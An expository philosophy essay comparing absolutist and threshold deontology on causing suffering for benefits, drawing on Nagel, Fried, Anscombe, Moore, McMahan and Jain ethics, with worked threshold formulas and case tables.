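# Absolutist and threshold deontology on causing suffering for the sake of benefits

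## Deontological rules and what would count as a practical difference

Deontology is a family of moral theories on which an act's results alone do not determine whether it is right. Most deontologists believe in rules against doing certain things to people, such as killing, torturing or lying to them, and think these rules hold even when breaking one would do more good. Absolutist deontologists think there are at least some rules that nobody may ever break, whatever the benefit, while threshold deontologists, also called moderate deontologists, think a person may break a rule once enough good is at stake.

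Absolutist and threshold deontology differ greatly in theory, but it is much less clear that they differ greatly in the decisions people actually face. Some philosophers think they almost never do. This matters for whether it is acceptable to cause suffering for the sake of a benefit, because defenders of nearly every real case (an interrogation, an animal experiment, a chicken farm) can point to some benefit.

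### The basic distinctions

Deontology is usually contrasted with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are compared with the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), by the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, illustrates a problem for consequentialism with a well-known case called Transplant. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, has enough organs to save them all. Almost everybody condemns killing the healthy patient, but if the one death and the five rescues are the only results that matter, a consequentialist has to conclude that the surgeon may do it, and in fact ought to.

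Deontologists explain that reaction with a constraint, which is a moral rule against a kind of act, such as harming an innocent person, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. It governs each person's own conduct. *Deontology*, a handbook chapter, gives the example of someone who can stop another person from killing two innocents only by killing one innocent herself. She should do it if all that mattered were minimizing the number of killings, but a deontologist who takes the constraint to be absolute forbids it. Nagel (1972) makes the same point in *War and Massacre*, an essay on the moral limits of warfare. He says absolutism requires people never to commit murder, but does not require them to prevent it by every possible means. If murder were only the worst in a list of evils, one murder that prevented several others would be justified, and the prohibition would not be absolute.

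Two further distinctions help to fix what a constraint covers. The first is between doing harm, which means causing it, and allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water until she drowns does harm, while someone who leaves a drowning stranger in deep water allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports the philosopher Warren Quinn's view that doing harm takes much stronger reasons to justify than allowing it. James Rachels had tried to undermine this with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn replies that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if acts of one kind are usually much harder to justify. The distinction, like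 a threshold, therefore concerns how much it takes to justify a harm.

The other distinction is between intending a harm, as an end or as a means, and foreseeing it as a side effect. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while the tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber but may excuse the tactical bomber, provided the military gain is large enough and the pilot tries to limit the deaths. In traditional Catholic versions, the ban on intended killing is absolute. Quinn's version instead requires more good to offset harm that comes from deliberately involving the victims in one's plan. So both absolutists and threshold deontologists can use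 the distinction.

An absolutist needs some limit of this sort. Nagel points out that an absolute ban on bringing about the death of an innocent person would be incoherent. If a doctor has enough medicine for only one of two patients, somebody dies whatever the doctor does, so the doctor could not avoid doing wrong. Nagel's absolutist therefore forbids doing certain things to people, and giving the medicine to one patient is not something the doctor does to the other. Where no prohibition applies, the absolutist tries to do good and prevent evil much as a consequentialist would.

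### The two rules in symbols

Suppose that a nuclear device is hidden, and that many innocent people will die unless somebody tortures one innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology varies the number of deaths from ten to a thousand to a million. An absolutist forbids the torture at every number. Many people regard this as a reductio of absolutism, and absolutists have answers to it. A threshold deontologist permits the torture once enough lives are at stake. If her threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, she forbids torture to save two people but permits it to save a thousand or a million.

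Now let an act cause a harm *h* of a kind that a constraint forbids, and let it secure a good *B*. The two rules are:

- **Absolutist:** forbid the act for every value of *B*.
- **Threshold:** permit the act if and only if *B* ≥ *T*(*h*).

*T*(*h*) is the threshold, the amount of good at which breaking the constraint becomes permissible. It may be the same for every wrong, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong, which philosophers call a sliding scale.

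If one scale can measure both the harm and the good, the threshold can also be written as a multiplier, *m* = *T*(*h*)/*h*, which is how many times larger than the harm the good has to be. A consequentialist choosing between acting and refraining uses a multiplier of 1. For an absolutist, no finite multiplier is large enough. Many views fall in between. Nagel gives the example of a prohibition on killing an innocent person that gives way when killing is the only means of preventing a very large evil, "say the deaths of fifty innocent people". Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, a thesis defending the threshold view, reads this as a weighting of 50 to 1, but grants that Nagel is not clearly a threshold deontologist. This case is convenient because it compares deaths with deaths. Cook expects the ratio to get very complicated for other kinds of harm and benefit, and does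 not attempt the conversion.

In Nagel's illustration, the killing has to be the only way to prevent the evil. *B* is therefore naturally read as including only the good that would be lost if everyone kept to the constraint, so it excludes any benefit also available by harmless means.

The threshold view also depends on what kind of good counts. Cook defines the view in terms of preventing sufficiently bad consequences. *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Alexander's critique of Moore's version, likewise summarizes Moore as giving special weight to averting horrible consequences, as opposed to making people who are already all right quite well off. This could matter a lot when the benefit is pleasure, convenience or profit. On a strict reading, such benefits contribute nothing to *B*, so no quantity of them reaches the threshold, and the threshold deontologist forbids the same acts as the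 absolutist in these cases. On a looser reading, they count for something, so the size of the total matters.

### When the rules come apart

To see what the threshold itself changes, imagine two deontologists who accept the same constraints, with the same scope, and differ only on whether enough good can override them. (If they also disagreed about whether, say, mild pain falls under the constraint, they would reach different verdicts for a reason that has nothing to do with thresholds.)

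If the harm lies outside the scope of the constraint, neither the absolutist nor the threshold deontologist has an objection based on that constraint. If the harm lies within the scope and *B* is smaller than *T*(*h*), both forbid the act. They disagree only if the harm lies within the scope and *B* is at least *T*(*h*), in which case the absolutist forbids the act and the threshold deontologist permits it.

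The two rules always disagree in theory, because for any finite threshold one can imagine a *B* that reaches it. They differ in practice only if there are real choices in which *B* reaches *T*(*h*) and the harm falls within the scope of the absolute rule.

With a multiplier of 50, the absolutist and the threshold deontologist both forbid a surgeon to kill one person to save five, or even forty-nine. They disagree only when the killing would save fifty or more. If nobody ever faces a choice in which killing one innocent person is the only way to save that many, the two will give the same advice about killing in every actual case and differ only about hypothetical ones.

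The test compares verdicts, and people can act alike even when their theories give different verdicts. Alexander describes the act beyond the threshold as permitted "and perhaps required". If it is only permitted, a threshold deontologist may refuse to torture anyone even with a million lives at stake, and so act just as an absolutist would. If it is required, it would be wrong for her to refuse.

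### The claim that the two views almost always agree

Moore thinks absolutism and threshold deontology would rarely differ in practice, at least on torture. His article *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) responded to the Landau Commission, which had examined interrogation by Israel's General Security Service and largely defended its methods. In a passage that Cook quotes from the republished version, Moore holds that torturing an innocent person requires a very high threshold of threatened harm, and that almost all the decisions an interrogator will really face, perhaps all of them, fall below it. Below the threshold, the ban operates "as absolutely as absolutism". Cook makes the more general claim that threshold deontology would "almost always" recommend the same action as absolutism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology, philosophers usually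 set the threshold so high that the results resemble those of pure absolutism.

These sources are not fully independent, because Moore co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, and Cook cites both the entry and Moore's passage as support. *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (McMahan 2008) provides more independent support, since it rejects absolutism outright. McMahan accepts that torture could be justified in an imaginary case where it would save a city from a nuclear bomb. But McMahan knows of no actual case of torture that would have met a high threshold for overriding the constraint against torturing the innocent, and concludes that the law should prohibit torture without exceptions. This claim rests on one philosopher's knowledge rather than a survey, but McMahan has no stake in making absolutism look harmless.

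The agreement Cook finds between absolutism and threshold deontology is partly true by definition. Cook is answering the philosopher Saul Smilansky, who thinks that a view with thresholds is a mixture of deontology and consequentialism and should not be called deontology. Cook replies that deontological considerations weigh far more than consequences in the theory, and that a view must have high thresholds to count as deontological at all. This definition excludes anyone who would break constraints for modest gains, so the remaining threshold deontologists are close to absolutists. Even a high threshold does not guarantee that the two views rarely disagree, because that also depends on how large the benefits are in the choices people face. A multiplier of 50 is high, but the views would still disagree often if real choices often offered a hundred times more good than harm.

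Saying that the two views "almost always" agree can mislead, because it only counts cases. The views disagree exactly when the good at stake is largest relative to the harm, so one disagreement in a thousand decisions could involve more lives than the other 999 decisions together.

McMahan has a different worry, about how people would use a threshold in practice. "Substantially greater" harm is a vague standard, and advocates of torture can insist in any case that the danger is great enough. McMahan thinks this makes the justification almost limitlessly permissive in practice. So the two rules might give the same verdicts when applied correctly and still lead to quite different behaviour, because only the threshold gives people something to argue about. Anyone deciding which rule to write into law has to consider how people will apply it as well as which verdicts are correct.

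The claim is limited mainly by the kinds of wrongs it considers. Moore wrote about torture, and Cook's main examples are murder and punishing the innocent. These are some of the worst things one person can do to another, so the thresholds are very high, and such an act is rarely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Neither condition obviously holds for lesser wrongs. Cook thinks the threshold for lying is probably much lower than for murder. Kant, as *Deontology* notes, held that lying is wrong even to prevent a murder. A threshold deontologist would presumably permit that lie, so the disagreement doesn't depend on hypothetical cases involving nuclear bombs.

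Harm to animals is even further from the cases Moore had in mind. The encyclopedia entry on deontology illustrates the sliding scale with the example that stepping on a snail takes much less to justify than stepping on a baby. If the threshold for harming an animal is low, fairly ordinary benefits might reach it, and an absolutist whose rule covers animals would then often disagree with the threshold deontologist. If the absolutist's rule covers only people, this disagreement does not arise. Agreement about torturing people is very little evidence of whether the two would agree about harming animals.

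Four factors could widen or close the gap between the rules. The height of the threshold determines how much good a harmful act must secure before the threshold deontologist permits it. Risk matters because many acts only change the chance of suffering, and an absolutist has to decide what chance of breaking a constraint rules an act out. Aggregation, which means adding up different individuals' benefits or harms into one total, could turn a very large number of small benefits into a *B* big enough to reach the threshold. Moral status, meaning how much and in what way a being counts morally for its own sake, affects both whether a constraint covers harm to an animal and how much good it takes to override that constraint.

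## The absolutist case, and what an absolute rule must leave out

In *Heaven*, Charles Fried, a legal philosopher who thinks torture is wrong in every possible circumstance, argues that an absolute rule can't be justified by how bad the forbidden acts are. If badness were all that mattered, a large enough benefit could always make up for it. Suppose a government enslaves a fairly small number of people, under mild conditions and for a limited time, to build roads that will serve millions for decades. The roads might well do more good than the slavery does harm. Someone who thinks the slavery is still wrong needs a reason that doesn't depend on weighing the good against the harm.

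### Reasons for ruling an act out

Kant offers such a reason in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argues that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because people constantly use one another harmlessly. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to it and gets paid. One of Kant's examples of treating someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. The lender cannot agree to what the man is really doing, because the plan only works if the lender doesn't know about it. Torturing someone for information also treats a person merely as a means, and is much worse.

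A torturer who treats the victim merely as a means does so no matter how many other people benefit. But a threshold deontologist can agree with this and still say that saving a million people justifies the torture. Kant rules this out by also claiming that persons have a dignity for which nothing else can be an equivalent. His rule against treating people merely as means depends on that claim to be absolute, so anyone who doubts the claim will probably doubt that the rule is absolute.

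In *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe applied an absolute rule to Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. She granted that the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, given the conditions at the time. But the Allies had helped to create those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender and ignoring Japan's attempts to negotiate. The absolutist and the threshold deontologist may therefore disagree less often than they seem to, because an act can look like the only way to prevent a disaster when the people considering it could still change the policy that makes it look necessary.

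Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) gives examples of acts that the "Hebrew-Christian" ethic forbids whatever the consequences. The examples quoted in *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) include killing the innocent, punishing one person for another's crime, treachery, idolatry, sodomy and adultery, but not causing suffering. Few secular philosophers would defend the whole list, so an argument that some acts are absolutely wrong still leaves open which ones.

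An absolute rule also has to be usable before anyone has weighed the consequences. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, reconstructs the reasoning Anscombe had in mind: this would be an act of a certain kind, acts of that kind are murder, so this would be murder. This reasoning works only if people can recognise a murder without first deciding whether the killing is justified. If "murder" just meant "unjustified killing", every consequentialist could accept an absolute ban on it. Likewise, an absolute ban on causing unjustified suffering is compatible with any view about which suffering is justified.

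Fried describes a constraint as a frame around the choices in which people weigh good against bad, rather than as one of the things they weigh. Like the rule against murder in Nagel's essay, the rule against torture is absolute, and it forbids torturing one torturer even to find the rest of his gang. Fried thinks torture is special because it uses pain to overwhelm the victim's capacity to choose, whereas a soldier in battle tries to stop an enemy, if necessary by killing him. This distinction is meant to explain why the ban on torture can be stricter than the ban on killing, even though, as the philosopher Moshe Halbertal objected, most people would rather be tortured than killed. The Lieber Code, the Union army's rules of war from 1863, similarly allowed soldiers to destroy the "life or limb" of armed enemies but not to torture anyone for a confession.

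A rule like Fried's does not depend on how much suffering an act causes. A burn on the battlefield can hurt more than some forms of torture, but the rule treats only the torture as absolutely wrong. The frame argument shows only that absolutism is consistent. Whether a particular act belongs outside the frame depends on a separate argument about that act.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Torture and Positive Law* (2005) that the ban on torture stands for a legal system's general commitment not to rule people through brutality, so making an exception would damage much more than one rule. Fried notes that this argument is about law and leaves open whether an individual willing to sacrifice the law might sometimes be justified in torturing.

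Nagel rejects the complaint, common among critics, that absolutists care more about keeping their own hands clean than about what happens to everyone else. He argues that the wish for clean hands cannot be what makes murder wrong, because murder could not dirty anyone's hands unless something were already wrong with it.

### The separateness of persons

Many deontologists appeal to the fact that people are separate from one another. Fried takes the idea from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) says that each person has an inviolability that even everyone else's welfare cannot override. Set out in steps, the argument for an absolute rule goes roughly like this:

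1. A person can reasonably accept a pain now for a larger benefit later, such as a root canal to avoid months of toothache. The same person bears the cost and gets the benefit.
2. When one person suffers so that others benefit, nobody is in that position. The victim has only the cost, and there is no larger person, made up of everyone involved, who comes out ahead.
3. So the reason that justifies the root canal does not justify making one person suffer for others.
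4. Anyone who makes the victim suffer therefore needs a different justification, and it has to be one that could be offered to the victim.
5. For some kinds of treatment, no benefit to other people is such a justification.

Nagel illustrates the fourth step. A rescuer can tell someone she is leaving behind in a fire that she has to save the others, but a torturer cannot really tell a prisoner that he has to pull out the prisoner's fingernails to get some names. Nagel admits that a utilitarian would be willing to say this and would expect a reasonable victim to see the point. He tentatively suggests that it would be a justification to the world at large rather than to the victim.

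The first three steps seem right, and they show that a larger total is not automatically a justification. The fifth, absolutist step doesn't follow from the others. Each of the million people a bomb would kill is also a separate person with only one life, and a threshold deontologist can say that to the victim.

An absolutist could try to close the gap by claiming that different people's losses never add up to anything worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that five deaths would then be no worse than one, so there would be no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, and no reason not to turn it away from one and towards five. Few deontologists accept this. The separateness of persons is therefore a good argument for having constraints, which both views accept, but a much weaker argument for making them absolute.

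### A rule against causing any suffering

The most literal absolute rule about suffering forbids causing any. Surgeons break it every day, and so do nurses who vaccinate babies. Parents break it when they send a child to her room. Anyone who leaves a partner who still loves them breaks it badly, and so does a woman who pepper-sprays a man attacking her.

Like the ban on bringing about deaths that Nagel called incoherent, the rule can also forbid every option. A judge who decides which of two parents will have custody of a child will make one of them miserable, and putting off the decision will make both miserable. If the rule covers allowing suffering as well as causing it, such cases are common. Changing a burned child's dressing hurts the child, but leaving it unchanged lets an infection do so. Even the strictest possible rule therefore leaves the judge and the child's nurse to choose on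 some other basis, most likely by comparing the total suffering each option involves.

In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) argues that "mistakenly high and strict" principles are a trap and do harm. Her target is pacifism. People who hear that all killing in war is wicked, but think they have to fight anyway, conclude that they have already compromised with evil and then set no limits on whom they kill. She compares this to a rule against owning property, which people would admire as an ideal of honesty while swindling each other in practice. She doesn't investigate how often this happens, but her argument gives absolutists a reason to keep their rule narrow, since a rule that everybody breaks every day is unlikely to stop anyone from doing something terrible.

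Jainism, an Indian religion, probably comes as close as any large tradition to living by a literal rule. Its first vow, *ahimsa* or non-injury, concerns harm to living things rather than suffering as such. Jains count plants and tiny beings in earth, water, fire and air as living things. Monks and nuns take *ahimsa* as a "great vow", promising not to harm any living thing in thought, word or deed, not to have others do so, and not to approve of it. They do not farm or cook. Many sweep insects out of the way before sitting down, and they stop travelling in the rainy season, when the ground is full of small creatures.

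Householders take a "lesser vow". They give up deliberately harming creatures that can move about, which rules out meat, but they accept some harm to plants and to the tiny beings. They may cook, build, run a business and defend themselves, although they should keep the harm as low as they can. (Ploughing kills animals in the soil, which is one reason many Jains have preferred trade to farming.)

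Jain monks can keep the great vow of nonviolence only because householders prepare their food, and even a monk's walking and breathing kill small creatures. The *Tattvartha Sutra*, an early text that the main Jain sects accept, defines violence as taking life through carelessness or passion. On the usual reading, a monk who crushes an insect despite watching where he is going has not broken his vow. So even the monks' rule depends on the state of mind of the person who does the harm, and the rule for householders has many more limits.

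### Four ways to narrow the rule

Western absolutists narrow their rules in similar ways. They may forbid causing suffering only when it is intended, only when the victim has not consented, only when it comes from using the victim, or only when the victim is innocent. The table shows whether each version, taken alone, still forbids some ordinary acts.

| Act | Intended suffering | Suffering without consent | Using the victim | Suffering of the innocent |
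|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating on a willing adult | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vaccinating a baby | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Punishing a child for the child's own good | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Leaving a partner | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Using pepper spray on an attacker | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An absolute rule that covers only intended suffering leaves out suffering that is only a side effect. A surgeon would be happy if the wound didn't hurt, and a person who leaves a partner isn't trying to cause grief. The rule would still cover pepper spray, which works by hurting people. But it would also leave out some suffering that many people would want a rule to cover. A factory owner whose fumes make the neighbours ill doesn't intend their illness. A farmer who crowds hens together to save money doesn't intend their suffering either, since the farmer would save just as much if the hens didn't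 mind.

Anscombe considers the distinction essential but attacks people who abuse it by making "a little speech" to themselves about what they really mean to do. She thinks people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves. *A Critical Analysis of Some of the Limitations* (1981), a Brown University dissertation on Fried and the philosopher Alan Donagan, rejects the limit altogether, arguing that there is no morally relevant difference between what people intend and what is under their control.

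If the rule forbids only suffering caused without consent, it permits surgery on willing adults, boxing matches and painful tattoos. But it still forbids vaccinating babies, who can't consent, and most breakups, since people rarely consent to being left. Absolutists can permit the vaccination by allowing treatment for the patient's own good. Nagel imagines telling a child before a painful operation that the child would agree if he could understand. That reasoning doesn't justify a breakup, because the partner being left may understand and still object.

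Consent may not extend to self-defence. Fried suggests in *Right and Wrong* that a robber in effect chooses to be injured by going after someone's property. Munzer (1979), reviewing the book in *Persons and Consequences*, finds this dubious, since the robber would much rather have the property without the injury and often never faces that choice squarely.

Some deontologists hold that the basic right is not to be used for other people's benefit without one's consent. A rule based on this right would not forbid any of the five acts in the table. For example, the woman who pepper-sprays her attacker isn't using him, because she would have been better off if he had stayed at home. But a torturer needs the prisoner and a farmer needs the hens, so the rule would protect the prisoner, and also the hens if it covers animals at all.

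But the limit also means that the rule doesn't cover cruelty that serves no purpose, or injuries that people cause while pursuing something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view have to add other rules, based on consequences, to explain why such harms are wrong. The view can also be stricter than its rivals. If everyone in a lifeboat will die unless the others kill and eat one of them, the view forbids the killing, while some other deontologists allow it because it only hastens a death that would have happened anyway.

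Anscombe and Nagel both use "innocent" to mean "not currently doing harm", rather than "not guilty". In this sense, a civilian hairdresser who supports an evil war is innocent, but a reluctant conscript driving a tank is not. A rule that protects only the innocent therefore doesn't forbid self-defence or most fighting between soldiers. It is harder to explain why attackers lose their protection. One answer is that they forfeit their right not to be killed, as some people think murderers do. Thomson (1976), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, points out that an attacker whose victim stops him is guilty only of an attempt, and doubts that even supporters of the death penalty would want it for an attempt.

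A captured bomber who refuses to say where the bomb is might not count as innocent, so limiting the rule to innocent people could also exclude the case people argue about most often. Fried rejects that exception, and asks whether it would be all right to torture the bomber's child if the bomber turned out to be immune to pain.

### Narrower rules and thresholds

Anscombe and Fried, like Nagel, will weigh consequences where the absolute rule does not apply. Every limit on the rule therefore removes some cases in which an absolutist would refuse a very large benefit.

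A case that Stuchlik takes from Anscombe shows how this works. A caver is stuck in a passage, with other people trapped behind him and water rising. They can escape by moving a rock, which will roll down and crush him. His death would be a side effect, since they don't need him dead in order to get out by the new exit. Compare three people's advice, with a threshold multiplier of 50:

| View | 5 people trapped | 60 people trapped |
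|---|---|---|
| Absolutist who forbids causing any innocent person's death | Don't move the rock | Don't move the rock |
| Absolutist who forbids only intended killing, and otherwise weighs lives | Move it | Move it |
| Threshold deontologist whose constraint also covers side effects | Don't move it | Move it |

With sixty people trapped, narrowing the absolute rule brings the absolutist into agreement with the threshold deontologist. With five, it creates a new disagreement, and the absolutist is now the more permissive of the two. A narrower scope reliably brings the views together only if both sides adopt it. If the threshold deontologist also ignored side effects in setting her constraint, they would agree in both cases. (Anscombe herself suggested that moving the rock would be murder if the caver's death was practically certain, which makes her rule wider again.)

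Some limits on absolute rules work more or less as thresholds. In *Right and Wrong* (1978), Fried defined physical harm so broadly that it included pinching, but held that the rule against it does not apply to trivial cases, or to killing one innocent person to save the rest of humanity from torture and death. Munzer objects that this makes the rule depend on consequences. If a pinch is exempt because it does so little harm, then the amount of harm determines whether the rule applies. Munzer also argues that it is more natural to say that a catastrophe overrides the rule than that the rule disappears. This second objection is about explanation, since an absolutist with an exception for catastrophes gives exactly the same advice as a threshold deontologist with a sufficiently high threshold. Fried later said "I was wrong in 1978" and withdrew the exception.

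### Catastrophes

An absolutist who makes no such exception has to say what people should do when keeping the rule would be disastrous. Anscombe's opponents asked whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million if a thousand was not enough. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a page of course notes, describes the philosopher Alan Gewirth's example in which terrorists credibly threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death.

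Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse. Kant also endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes. Gewirth argues that the terrorists would be choosing to kill the city's people, so they, not Abrams, would be responsible for the deaths. That seems a fair account of blame, but it doesn't apply when the threat is a flood or an accident.

Fried defends the absolute rule by asking what people would become if they survived through torture. If a surgeon killed one patient for his organs, Fried says, the patients who received them would live on as cannibals. This might persuade a government, or a patient who knew where the organs came from. It is an odd argument to apply to the city's children, who would have tortured nobody. Fried admits that refusing may achieve nothing except keeping the person who refuses from doing wrong.

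Anscombe sometimes declined to discuss such cases. *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* recalls her remark that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to execute the innocent shows "a corrupt mind". Nagel gives a better reason for this attitude. Once officials start calculating whether an atrocity would be useful, he says, they can excuse almost anything, which is close to McMahan's worry about thresholds. But a threshold deontologist could accept this as practical advice, and it doesn't help someone who already faces the choice. For that person, refusing to deliberate amounts to obeying the rule and accepting the result.

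According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams held that situations of moral horror are "beyond morality", and even beyond reason, and that people in them simply act. He expected them to do what they had to, which might include torturing an innocent person to prevent a nuclear holocaust. His view could therefore lead to the same act as threshold deontology, and it raises the same difficulty, because someone has to judge when a situation is horrible enough.

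Nagel's own position is somewhere in between. He thinks people should keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is overwhelmingly strong and extremely certain. It may then be impossible to keep to them, but breaking them still "does not become all right". He calls this situation a moral blind alley, where every option is wrong. Someone with this view might torture in the same cases as a threshold deontologist and differ only in thinking that it was wrong.

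That difference could still affect what happens afterwards. Pomona College's *Nagel's absolutism*, another set of course notes, suggests that a government that hurt innocent people to prevent a terrorist attack would owe them compensation because it had wronged them. But threshold deontologists can call for compensation too. Munzer, who rejects absolutism, thinks overriding someone's right can be justified, at least if the person who does it pays compensation.

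## How threshold deontology weighs harm against benefit

Threshold deontology developed gradually. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross imagined someone who could produce 1,000 units of good for one person by keeping a promise, or 1,001 units for somebody else by breaking it. Ross thought that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise. He called the duty to keep promises a prima facie duty, meaning that it settles what to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Not harming others is another prima facie duty, which Ross thought was generally stricter than the duty to benefit them. He gave no figure for how much good it takes to override a duty, but his prima facie duties already closely resemble constraints with thresholds.

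Nagel's figure of fifty deaths, from 1972, was only an illustration. Two years later Robert Nozick defended very strong rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, but said in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate them to prevent a catastrophe. Judith Jarvis Thomson addressed the question in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), arguing that people may infringe a right only if those who gain would benefit sufficiently more from the infringement than the right's holder would from having it respected. How much more depends on how stringent the right is, and a right is more stringent the worse its infringement would be for the holder. Moore was defending thresholds in his work on torture at about the same time, and Shelly Kagan discussed the view as "moderate" deontology in his textbook *Normative Ethics* (1998).

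The best argument for threshold deontology is that it gives plausible answers in two kinds of case, while each of its rivals does so in only one. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) describes a bomb that will kill everyone from Washington to Boston. Janik can stop it only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, who will die as a result. Johnson compares him with Leona, a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one for organs. Many people think Janik may kill but Leona may not. A threshold deontologist can accept both judgements, whereas consequentialists have trouble explaining why Leona may not kill, and absolutists have to say that Janik may not either.

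Threshold deontology fits both judgements, but it still has to explain them. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) summarises Alexander's worry that deontologists add thresholds ad hoc, only to escape counterexamples. Johnson tries to give a deontological reason for having them. Respecting people's dignity, Johnson argues, means not treating them in certain ways, but also acknowledging everyone whom one's actions or inaction will affect. The millions of people Janik could save have dignity too. This is a reasonable explanation of why numbers should matter at some point, but Leona's five patients also have dignity, so it doesn't explain why five is too few. Whether anyone can set the threshold without being arbitrary is a separate problem.

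### Three forms of threshold

The legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, want to add constraints to the economist's method of comparing costs with benefits. They propose using mathematical threshold functions to decide whether an act or a legal rule may override a constraint. The threshold *T*(*h*) for a harm *h* can then take three simple forms:

- **Fixed surplus:** *T*(*h*) = *h* + *K*. The good must exceed the harm by a set amount, *K*.
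- **Multiple:** *T*(*h*) = *m* × *h*. The good must be at least *m* times as large as the harm.
- **Both:** *T*(*h*) = *m* × *h* + *K*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an even simpler version, in which the threshold is the same however serious the wrong. Taken literally, a threshold that was always fifty lives would have the absurd result of allowing someone to kill sixty people to save fifty. The fixed surplus avoids this by first requiring the good to make up for the harm.

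Suppose that one unit of harm is a day of severe pain for one person, and that officials can sometimes spare people this pain only by inflicting it on others. Let *K* be 40 and *m* be 5. The table shows how each rule applies to three choices. The numbers in brackets are how many people the officials would have to spare.

| Choice | Fixed surplus | Multiple | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt 1 person to spare 20 | Forbid (41) | Permit (5) | Forbid (45) |
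| Hurt 5 people to spare 60 | Permit (45) | Permit (25) | Forbid (65) |
| Hurt 20 people to spare 80 | Permit (60) | Forbid (100) | Forbid (140) |

The fixed surplus is strict about small harms and lenient about large ones. It requires officials who hurt one person to spare 41, but officials who hurt 1,000 people to spare only 1,040. A multiple requires the same ratio of people spared to people hurt at every scale. Two people who both say they believe in "a high threshold" could therefore disagree about most real cases if one means a fixed surplus and the other means a multiple.

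When *K* is 0, setting the multiplier *m* to 1 gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and raising *m* makes the rule stricter. If hurting one person would spare a million, the rule forbids it whenever *m* is above a million. But with *m* at two million, the rule would still let the officials hurt one person to spare two million, so it becomes absolutist only if *m* has no upper limit. The same is true of *K*.

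Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that a single ratio of lives saved to lives taken can match people's judgements. Someone might think it permissible to kill ten innocent people only if this would save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Under the same ratio, it would be wrong to use an atomic bomb that killed ten million innocent people but saved the human race of seven billion, because that is only 700 to 1. Wonnell thinks these are separate moral issues and that no linear rule can settle both.

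A rule that combines a multiple with a fixed sum can give both answers. With a multiplier of 500 and a *K* of 5,000, killing ten people requires saving exactly ten thousand, and killing ten million requires saving about five billion. But under this rule, killing one person requires saving 5,500 people, while killing a second person in the same act requires saving only 500 more. Suppose somebody could kill ten people, and each killing would save a thousand. The rule forbids each killing on its own, but permits all ten if they count as one act. It seems wrong that the victims' protection should depend on how someone counts acts, so Wonnell may be right to doubt these formulas, even though this one can give both answers.

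### Which benefits count

In all of these examples, the good consists of preventing the same kind of harm that the act causes. Many real benefits are of other kinds, and threshold deontologists disagree about whether to count them. Cook and Moore concentrate on preventing bad consequences, but Zamir and Medina let a constraint give way when "enough good (or bad) is at stake", and Thomson's formula measures benefit only by how much better off the people who gain would be.

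Suppose a television company wants to put an unsuspecting man through an hour of terror for a prank show, and the viewers' total enjoyment is 10,000 times as large as the harm to him. (Whether small pleasures add up in this way is another question.) Someone who counts enjoyment as a benefit will permit the show even with a multiplier of 5,000. For someone who counts only harm prevented, *B* is zero because the show prevents none, so the show is forbidden even with a multiplier of 2.

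So two threshold deontologists who agree about whether enjoyment counts will agree about the show, even if one sets the multiplier at 50 and the other at 5,000. If they disagree about whether enjoyment counts, they could reach opposite conclusions even if both accept a multiplier of 50.

A threshold deontologist could compromise by counting enjoyment at a discount. If each unit of enjoyment counts for a hundredth as much as a unit of harm prevented, the show's benefit falls to 100 times the harm. A multiplier of 50 then permits the show and a multiplier of 500 forbids it, so the choice of multiplier matters again. But an audience ten times larger would satisfy the stricter multiplier too. A discount only raises the amount of enjoyment needed. To rule enjoyment out altogether, a threshold deontologist has to give it no weight. This amounts to giving the prevention of harm lexical priority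 over enjoyment, so that no amount of enjoyment can outweigh it. Wonnell notes that Zamir and Medina discuss a similar priority of lives over money.

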